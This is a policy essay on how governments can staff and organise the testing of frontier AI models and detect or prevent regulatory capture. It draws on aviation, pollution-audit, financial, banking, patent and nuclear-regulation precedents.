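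In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre's web page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that month. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to suit the industry.

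The June order against Anthropic is the best available test of CAISI's influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall was briefed on its capabilities, yet the evaluations seem to have had little effect on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. A government can therefore fund expert testing and still make little use of it. A statute could prevent this by requiring the official who signs a stop order to obtain the testing body's findings and publish at least a summary.

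The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by contrast strong legal powers but few staff to evaluate models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that from 2 August 2026 the office could demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. The office employs many of its specialists as contract agents, whose pay follows a scale common to all EU institutions. In 2025 it also invited outside contractors to bid for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety.

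### Access by agreement and access by law

Officials can test a product already on sale without anyone's consent. American road-safety officials crash-test cars and publish the results, and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 because its developer had released the weights. Before release, however, a model exists only on the developer's servers, so officials need the developer to give them access.

Britain and the United States get access to companies' AI models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). More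 than a month later it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to.

Voluntary agreements can work well. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. Companies also tell the institute how they tried to fix the faults it finds, and its testers then test again. A company answering a legal demand through its lawyers might be less forthcoming.

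But under an agreement, the developer decides what to show. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, whereas the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both may be true if companies discuss their safeguards but not their training. The institute cannot order a company to delay a model, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it will want to see their next models. There is little sign that this has made it lenient, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. However, the public sees only the findings it publishes.

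The EU now depends less on companies' goodwill. Before August, it had to negotiate for weeks to be offered access to Mythos. Its new powers still have a gap because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, which makes access more certain after release than before. A company can also respond slowly and hand over only what a demand literally asks for, so the AI Office needs staff who can notice what is missing.

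Britain's testers thus lack legal powers, while the EU has the powers but few testers. Britain's problem looks quicker to fix, because a parliament can pass an access law within a session, whereas the institute needed nearly three years to reach its present size. The voluntary arrangement could continue under such a law, with officials using their legal powers only if a company stopped cooperating.

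### How many testers are enough?

A simple sum gives an idea of what 36 people can do. The number of full evaluations that a unit can finish in a year is:

(testers × working weeks − person-weeks spent on incidents) ÷ person-weeks per evaluation

Every number here except the staff of 36 is an assumption. Suppose that 24 of the 36 test models while the others manage, write and handle legal work. Each tester works 44 weeks a year, and a full evaluation takes eight people five weeks, or 40 person-weeks. The unit then has 24 × 44 = 1,056 person-weeks a year, enough for 26 evaluations. If six developers each release five frontier models a year, the unit will have 30 models to test and will be unable to evaluate four of them.

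Incidents make this much worse. After an event like the July break-in at Hugging Face, officials have to reconstruct what the models did, check the company's account, and test the fix. If each serious incident takes ten people eight weeks and there are five a year, that work uses 400 person-weeks. The remaining 656 are enough for 16 evaluations, just over half of the year's releases.

| Assumed testers | Person-weeks per evaluation | Evaluations a year, no incidents | Evaluations a year, five incidents |
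|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of the EU unit's 36 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
| 24 of the EU unit's 36 | 80 | 13 | 8 |
| All 36 | 40 | 39 | 29 |
| 50, about half the UK institute's technical staff | 40 | 55 | 45 |

The work each evaluation takes matters as much as the number of testers, and it is probably increasing because someone has to read through what an agent did at each step. To cover all 30 releases and five incidents, the EU unit would need 37 testers instead of 24 if each evaluation took 40 person-weeks, and 64 if each took 80.

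A unit with enough testers for the year's total can also fall short when several models arrive at once. In a review window of 30 days, like the one in the American executive order of June, 24 testers have about 100 person-weeks between them, enough to fully evaluate two models. If a third developer applies in the same month, the unit has to test less thoroughly or ask that developer to wait, which the developer can refuse to do under a voluntary scheme.

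The unit could save time by sorting releases. If it gave ten major models a full evaluation and twenty minor ones a lighter check of ten person-weeks each, the whole programme with five incidents would take 1,000 person-weeks, just within its capacity. But someone would have to judge which releases are minor. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and some of these updates are only repairs. A regulator that accepts the developer's description of a change as minor may miss an important one, which is part of what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

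### Boeing's own inspectors

The main alternative to hiring inspectors is to let someone else inspect on the state's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to approve parts of a design in its name, while the manufacturer still pays them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all of this work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also had a good safety record, with very few deaths on American passenger airlines in the preceding decade.

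The 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft with larger engines, which changed how it handled in certain conditions. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so.

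By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. A 2020 investigation by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly, a delay he judged catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed a response within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the test, but none told the agency.

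Boeing later made the software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the company had not given the FAA's certification engineers documents explaining this change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but the engineers responsible for the safety assessment did not. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

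Congress changed the system at the end of 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign FAA advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA may not delegate work on a new critical design feature until it has checked the feature's underlying assumptions, including how quickly pilots will react. In 2024 an expert panel set up by the act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for retaliation against employees acting for the FAA.

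An AI developer's testing team has less protection than Boeing's inspectors had even before the 2020 reform of aircraft certification. American officials do not approve the team's members, and the team does not act on the government's behalf. A government that relies on such teams could borrow several of the 2020 rules, such as protecting testers' contact with the regulator and requiring developers to report any change to a model after its evaluation. It would still need its own engineers to question assumptions like Boeing's that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds.

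### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Third-party audits are checks by an outside body other than the regulator. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that they may not solve the problem of employees judging their own company if the company hires the auditor. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and the factories traditionally chose their auditors and paid them directly. An auditor who reported high pollution readings risked losing the client.

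*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 factories. They left about half the factories under the old system. They assigned auditors at random to the other half and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

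Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference did not come from recruiting more honest people. Factories under the new rules cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely factories differ). Most of the cuts came from the heaviest polluters, who had the most to fear because the regulator tended to punish only extreme violations.

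The researchers changed several things together, so a legislator cannot learn from the trial whether random assignment would work without the repeat measurements, or central payment without random assignment. Pollution auditors also had standard instruments and a numerical limit, whereas an AI auditor has to choose the tests, and two honest auditors might disagree. But the freedom to choose tests probably also makes it easier for an auditor to please a client.

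Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois's SB 315 will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. If the developer both selects and pays its auditor, the arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat. Even this is better than no audit, since an outsider sees the evidence and has a reputation to lose. The state could improve it cheaply by having the developer pay a fixed fee into a fund and letting an official draw the auditor's name.

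California is about to start designating and overseeing the organisations that verify AI risks, under a scheme that grew out of SB 813. Designation lets the state exclude verifiers that are incompetent or too lenient, but if developers can choose among the approved ones, each verifier will still have an incentive to be lenient to win business. The 2025 text of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would keep a public list of them and take complaints of misconduct. A register like this helps to punish bad auditors, but someone has to catch them first, which the repeat measurements in Gujarat helped to do.

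Ramzanali and Lenhart also describe a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers and that later leaked. It would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and it would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Industry money does not necessarily compromise an evaluation, since it can be paid through a central pool. The danger in Gujarat was that a factory could withhold payment from an auditor it disliked. According to the Associated Press, AI companies can already limit the access of the independent evaluators their chief executives praise, or choose not to use them at all.

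Gujarat's remedy of drawing lots may be hard to copy while few organisations can test a frontier model. Drawing among three evaluators gives less protection than drawing among dozens, especially if all three have other contracts with the same developers. The same scarcity affects the tests that governments borrow. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI worked with the American centre on a set of 600 chemistry questions that measure how much a model would help a novice with work that could also contribute to a weapon. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. That gives the government a better test than it might have built alone. But Meta, which trains frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the government should at least have the right to inspect and change the questions.

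Audits reduce the state's work but do not eliminate it. On the earlier assumptions, a unit that repeated one audit in five would carry out six full evaluations a year instead of 30. With five incidents, it would need 15 testers instead of 37, probably fewer than the EU unit has now. The saving is real only if the unit can do those six evaluations well and the auditors do not know which audits it will repeat.

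### Private regulators and the FINRA proposal

Some proposals would have private bodies set standards as well as check compliance with them. In Ball's version, the government authorises and oversees several private organisations, and a developer may choose to join one. If the organisation finds that the developer has met a heightened standard of care, the law protects the developer from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The organisations compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and the state can see which approach works.

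Ball argues that a single government regulator would be unlikely to adapt fast enough. He wants the private bodies to supervise the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because rules tied to a particular model soon go out of date. He also thinks the state can begin without a massive increase in its own capacity, since only a few firms build frontier systems. This makes his proposal attractive to a government that cannot fill 37 testing posts.

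Competition among the organisations could still recreate the problem seen in Gujarat, with developers choosing the body that asks least of them. Ball foresees this race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but they depend on a government office that can recognise lax supervision. The legal protection may also be a weak incentive. Injuries from AI are hard to trace to one product, so a developer that expects to win its lawsuits has little reason to accept supervision in exchange for immunity, though one that fears large and unpredictable claims would have more.

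In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, examines the brokers, and can fine or expel them. Its members' fees fund it, so it is not bound by public budgets or pay scales. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

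Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because a public agency supervises it. FINRA enforces its own rules and the securities laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves and oversees its work. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC could review the decision. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight, and expects a similar body for AI to do worse with no public agency overseeing it.

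FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without endangering itself. A similar body for AI companies might have only six members, and it could lose a good part of its income and most of its authority if the largest left. Congress could require membership, as it does for most brokers, and set the fees by law. Congress would also have to pass safety rules for the body to enforce and give a public agency enough testers to tell when the body has been too lenient with a member.

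## Detecting regulatory capture and guarding against it

An official who approves a faulty AI model may have missed the fault, obeyed a minister, or come to share the developer's view. Hiring more testers would help if she missed the fault, but not if the developer has won her over. People allege this kind of regulatory capture far more often than they prove it, and a government that misidentifies the cause of lax regulation will probably choose the wrong remedy.

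### How firms win over a regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, firms have concentrated stakes in a rule, so they have stronger reasons to influence it than consumers, whose interests are dispersed. Suppose a rule lets five firms overcharge 50 million customers by $2 a year. The firms gain $100 million a year, or $20 million each, which easily pays for lawyers and lobbyists. Each customer loses only $2, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon writing to the regulator. Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this line in arguing that large technology companies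 will shape any law written specially for AI.

Stigler mainly had in mind firms that want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that firms now more often try to weaken or avoid rules, which they call corrosive capture. In both cases, a few firms gain a lot while the losses are spread across many people. A weaker safety rule, for example, can save a developer millions of dollars while adding only a slight risk to each of millions of people. Both kinds of capture can occur in the same law, such as an approval law that is too expensive for small developers to satisfy and too vague to stop large ones.

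Stigler's theory explains why firms try harder than consumers to influence regulators, but it covers less of what happens inside the agency. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models that. In the model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out what a firm knows about itself. The agency sometimes obtains evidence that would cost the firm money. It cannot forge such evidence, but it can hide what it finds, and the firm can reward it for doing so. In the paper, the evidence shows that the firm's costs are low, which would let the legislature pay the firm less, but the same reasoning applies to evidence of a safety fault.

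Suppose a government tester finds a fault that would delay a model by two months and cost the developer $20 million. The developer gains if it can keep her quiet for less than that. It can't safely give her cash, so it has to offer something deniable, such as the prospect of a good job. Such favours cost the developer more than they are worth to her, but even if it has to spend $20 for every $1 of value she receives, it can offer her up to $1 million worth. If nobody else will ever find the fault, she risks nothing by accepting.

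If a second team has a 50% chance of finding and reporting the same fault, the tester's silence saves the developer the $20 million only half the time. Her silence is then worth $10 million to the developer, and the most she can receive falls to $500,000. She also has a 50% chance of being exposed. If exposure would cost her $800,000 in lost earnings and pension, her expected loss is $400,000, so she gains at most $100,000 by staying silent. If a limit on taking jobs in the industry also forces the developer to use less efficient favours, which cost it $50 for each $1 of value to her, the most she can receive drops to $200,000. That is less than her expected loss, so she does better by reporting the fault.

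| Arrangement | What silence is worth to the developer | Most the tester can receive | Her expected loss from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | $20 million | $1 million | None |
| Second team added | $10 million | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Second team and a limit on industry jobs | $10 million | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The figures are invented, and most testers care about more than money. But the example shows how several modest safeguards can be enough together when none would be enough alone. Laffont and Tirole also consider paying the agency for damaging evidence. With only one tester, that reward would have to exceed $1 million per fault. It would also tempt AI testers to exaggerate, because the seriousness of a fault in AI is a matter of judgement. A government can instead reduce how much the developer stands to lose. If the fault led to a restriction on one feature, costing the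 developer $4 million, the most a lone tester could receive would be $200,000.

Firms can also influence officials without offering them anything. A company or its allies can cause information overload by sending a regulator more material than its staff can assess, so the staff check less of it. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, which scholars call cultural capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on the legal scholar James Kwak to describe three routes: officials tend to adopt the views of people they regard as their own kind, people they know socially, and people they look up to. Officials influenced this way sincerely believe they are serving the public. Limits on gifts and jobs would not change their minds, and investigators would find no suspicious payment.

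### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers reach for capture to explain almost any regulatory failure. They compare this to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him arguing with his father a few days earlier. Their own definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, covers regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things:

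1. what the public interest required;
2. that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry intended the move and caused it.

The hardest part of detecting capture in AI regulation is defining the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 goals. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that investigators could rely on statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, and look for policy that serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose. The European Union could use its AI Act this way, and California its disclosure law, but the US federal government has no comparable statute on frontier models. The method also cannot detect capture of the legislature, because a law that companies weakened before it passed would become the standard for judging the agency.

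Lobbying by itself proves only that companies tried to get something. They may have failed, officials may have intended to make the change anyway, or the change may have been a good one. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That is a good reason to look for capture, but it does not show which rules changed, if any.

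The evidence for several famous cases of regulatory capture is weaker than their reputation suggests. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have since quoted his letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by an interested party. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers attributed this to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Research summarised by Carpenter and Moss found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

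Outsiders can neither establish nor rule out regulatory capture in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. The order invites suspicion because Amazon, which sells rival models, had reportedly raised the alarm. But a single order is not a consistent pattern, and without the government's analysis of how dangerous the fault was, outsiders cannot tell whether the public interest required a shutdown.

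Even proven capture does not always justify scrapping a rule. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the rule still does more good than harm, and strong if it leaves the public worse off than having no rule. In a simplified form of their equation, a rule's net benefit is its benefit minus its cost and the loss caused by capture. Suppose mandatory testing prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million. If companies win exemptions that reduce that benefit by $30 million, the rule is still worth $30 million a year, and the government should close the exemptions. If the exemptions reduce it by $70 million, the public would be better off without the rule unless the government can repair it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare. Dickinson responds to the danger of capture differently, and wants governments to rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and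 injury, wherever they can. That would give companies fewer special rules to shape, but such laws mostly act after the harm has happened.

### What the AI studies show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society, most of them in the United States. They asked what captured AI policy would look like and which channels of influence companies were using. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Only one expert mentioned information overload. Seven worried that officials defer to technology executives' expertise or social standing, but nobody reported that officials had come to identify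 with the AI industry, as Kwak says happened in finance.

The experts mostly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model already costs billions. This is some evidence against applying Stigler's original version to frontier AI, though that version may matter more for smaller companies that build products on other firms' models.

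These interviews are useful for deciding where to look, because much influence is private and people who work near it notice things that no public record contains. But the sample was small and partly a convenience sample, and the researchers contacted nobody employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. On the Carpenter and Moss test, the study offers testimony about what companies do but does not trace a policy change to them. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was.

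In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) conclude, more alarmingly, that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to hyping a technology, and recorded 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories published around four events: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection of articles about capture that the researchers had shared among themselves.

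The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. The 25 hand-collected articles contained 79 instances, or about 3.2 each, while the Reuters stories contained 170, or about 2.3 each. Coders found lobbying in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two coders read each article separately. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The categories leave room for interpretation, so another team might well arrive at a different total.

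A larger difficulty is that a "capture mechanism" can occur without capture. A company can break a privacy law, or a chief executive can exaggerate what a product does, without influencing regulation. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their count therefore contributes mainly to the third part of the test, by documenting conduct that could influence policy, and does not settle the first two.

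Their paper does mention a claim that could be properly tested, citing reports that the European Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it had fully come into force. The original act provides a measure of the public interest, and comparing it with the simplified text would show what changed. An investigator would still need to separate the companies' influence from that of governments that already wanted lighter rules to promote growth. Dated drafts and meeting records could help, especially if a company's wording appeared in a submission before it appeared in the Commission's text.

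*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one channel, public comments, with much more data. American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before deciding. The researchers collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 of the comments. If companies were capturing agencies by overwhelming them with technical evidence, the companies' comments should contain a lot of it.

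At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, public bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, which may mean that companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Only 38 commenters, including universities, civil society groups and businesses, produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. The paper's discussion says that businesses most often cite their own research, but in its figures 40% of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses.

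Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That seems too strong, at least for overload, which works through volume, because the study compared comments of equal length and excluded secondary attachments and mass campaigns. Citations are also a poor measure of a company's informational advantage. The most valuable thing a developer can tell a regulator is usually an unpublished test result, which has no citation and which the developer may prefer to share in a private meeting. The study also did not measure what the agencies did next, so it cannot show that policy changed.

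Tran and colleagues describe earlier work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that American agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues also report an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect themselves in court. A good study of AI rules would therefore compare the proposed and final texts and include the changes that companies requested but did not get.

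### Stronger evidence from banks and patents

Researchers on banking and patents have come closer to isolating causes, because officials in those fields make thousands of similar decisions. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares the ratings that federal and state supervisors in the United States give the same banks. The two take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule and apply the same rules. Because a bank cannot choose which regulator examines it in a particular year, differences between banks are unlikely to explain differences between the two regulators' ratings.

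Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks reported worse loans and held more capital under federal supervisors. This is good evidence that the choice of regulator changes how strictly a rule is enforced. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

The state supervisors' leniency is not good evidence of capture, however. The researchers found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs in banking. The leniency seemed to come from giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. An AI regulator whose minister wants a data centre in the region could become lenient in the same way without receiving a favour from anyone. The same method could be used for AI, with two testing bodies taking turns to examine each developer's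 models. A persistent gap between their findings would show that one was more lenient, although with so few developers it might take years to tell a real gap from chance.

Patent examiners offer better evidence on how the prospect of industry jobs affects regulators. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other applicants. Later inventors cited these patents less, which suggests that they were of lower quality and that the examiners had not simply joined firms with good applications. Much of the leniency also extended to other firms that might have hired the examiners.

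Of all these studies, this one comes closest to meeting the Carpenter and Moss test. The patent office is supposed to grant patents only for real inventions, its decisions shifted in favour of certain firms, and the prospect of a job in industry is a plausible cause. It is uncertain whether the firms intended this, since examiners may have been lenient without being asked, to please people they hoped to work for. The findings may not carry over fully to AI testing, where a developer might prefer to hire the tester who found the most serious faults, because it needs that skill.

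### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Some regulators are lenient because the law requires them to promote the industry they oversee. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The AEC separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners.

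The conflict affected what the public learned. In the mid-1960s the AEC had experts update a 1957 study of what a severe reactor accident could do. They found that the consequences could be much worse than first estimated, and the AEC left the work unpublished until 1973. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency withheld damaging evidence, but here the agency had its own motive, because the findings would have hurt the industry it was supposed to build up. In 1972 and 1973, long public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted whether the systems would work.

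Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The AEC's reactor regulators moved to the NRC and kept many of their habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. Within months, the split had removed the regulators' conflicting duty to promote nuclear power, but their outlook changed much more slowly.

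The AEC also shows why diagnosis matters. Congress had written the double mandate, so an official who favoured nuclear power was doing part of her job. Moss and Carpenter describe similar findings about the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore oil regulator that the Interior Department broke up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The industry pressed the service, but voters and elected politicians also pushed it to favour the industry and gave it aims that may have been incompatible. A ban on gifts from oil companies would not have removed that political pressure or reconciled those aims.

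Several government bodies that test or regulate AI also promote industry or belong to a department that does. The American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, and its new name refers to "advancing innovation". The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the ministry that tries to attract AI investment, and the EU's AI Office both enforces the AI Act and supports the European AI industry. These arrangements don't prove that the bodies' findings are biased, but a government could cheaply guard against bias by giving its testing body its own head with a fixed term, the right to publish without ministerial approval, and no targets for investment or adoption.

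Critics of the NRC say that the split made it too cautious. An agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but not for power stations that never get built, so it has reason to keep asking for more analysis. Power companies eventually cancelled every American reactor they ordered in the years after 1973, but the slump began before the NRC existed, and growth in electricity demand was slowing while borrowing became more expensive. Claims of overregulation need as much causal evidence as claims of capture. Congress nevertheless told the NRC in 2024 to amend its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

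An AI regulator could become too cautious, and a fear of looking captured might make this worse. Officials might refuse to meet developers, or hold back a useful medical model because only approving it puts them at personal risk. A legislature can set review deadlines and require the agency to report the harm its delays cause, without making it responsible for the industry's growth.

### The other safeguards and their costs

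**Funding.** An agency that depends on the industry or on a hostile legislature for each year's money can be starved into leniency. Fees set by law are steadier, and they spare the taxpayer. American drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their products since 1992, and the money lets the agency employ many more reviewers. But Congress has to renew the scheme every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over review times and other goals. A fee for AI developers would be safer if it did not expire, and if the agency received the money whether it approved a model or not. (How auditors are paid raises a similar problem.)

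Rotating inspectors between firms leaves less time for friendships and unspoken bargains to develop, but it also loses knowledge of each firm's systems. Suppose 24 testers cover six developers, four to each. If one of the four moves on every six months, each tester stays with a developer for two years, and three of the team always have some experience of it. A unit with only one specialist in, say, biological risks cannot rotate that person, but it could have an outside scientist repeat some of her work.

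Many governments make officials wait a year or more before they join a company they have overseen. The patent study suggests that such a rule should cover more than the firms an official has dealt with, since examiners were also lenient toward other possible employers. But a broad rule would badly hurt recruitment in AI, where most of the other jobs are with developers. The UK institute could pay departing staff during the wait. If ten people left each year, each on the top advertised research salary of £145,000, a one-year wait would cost £1.45 million annually, about 2% of the institute's budget. Even then, some candidates would refuse to spend a year away from a field that changes so quickly.

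Narrower rules lose less talent. They can require officials to stop working on a company's case as soon as they begin discussing a job with it, and to sell their shares before taking office. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between industry and government in the articles they studied, and in four of them an official still held a stake in a company while in office. Selling the stake removes that conflict while the government keeps the official's expertise. These rules need enforcement, however, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices review conflicts less rigorously in AI than in older fields because they know too little about the industry.

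One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed reported that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023 were with industry. Outsiders can calculate this figure only because the Commission publishes a register of meetings. Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough to restrain companies, and one described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible. Researchers can learn little about influence from names and dates alone. A register would be more useful if it also recorded what the company asked for and what documents it gave officials, so that researchers could compare them with the final decision. Companies might then say less about security flaws, but the agency could wait to publish those entries until the developer had fixed the flaw.

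Many important decisions leave no final text to compare. A captured AI regulator would probably see a worrying test result and do nothing, rather than announce a bad rule. Moss and Carpenter report a proposal for the White House office that reviews American regulations to also review agencies' failures to act. An AI agency could record every serious fault its staff report and, when an official decides not to act, that official's name and reason. Moss and Carpenter also mention appointing internal "devil's advocates" to argue the unpopular side. This might help against a shared outlook, since most of the other safeguards are designed for officials who know they are doing something wrong.

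### Why a regulator still needs the industry

A regulator that kept companies at a distance would have to judge systems it did not understand. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because it gives officials information and expertise they lack. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in a very complex field even an honest regulator has to rely on companies for information, and its decisions will tend to look favourable to them. Such regulation may still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. His argument is a serious objection to inferring capture from an industry-friendly result.

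Dividing testing between two bodies makes a corrupt bargain more expensive, as the example of the $20 million fault showed. But if the problem is that officials know too little, two small bodies will each know less than one large one and depend more on the developer. A country with 20 competent testers should probably keep them together and pay for occasional outside checks, while one with 200 has enough to staff two bodies.

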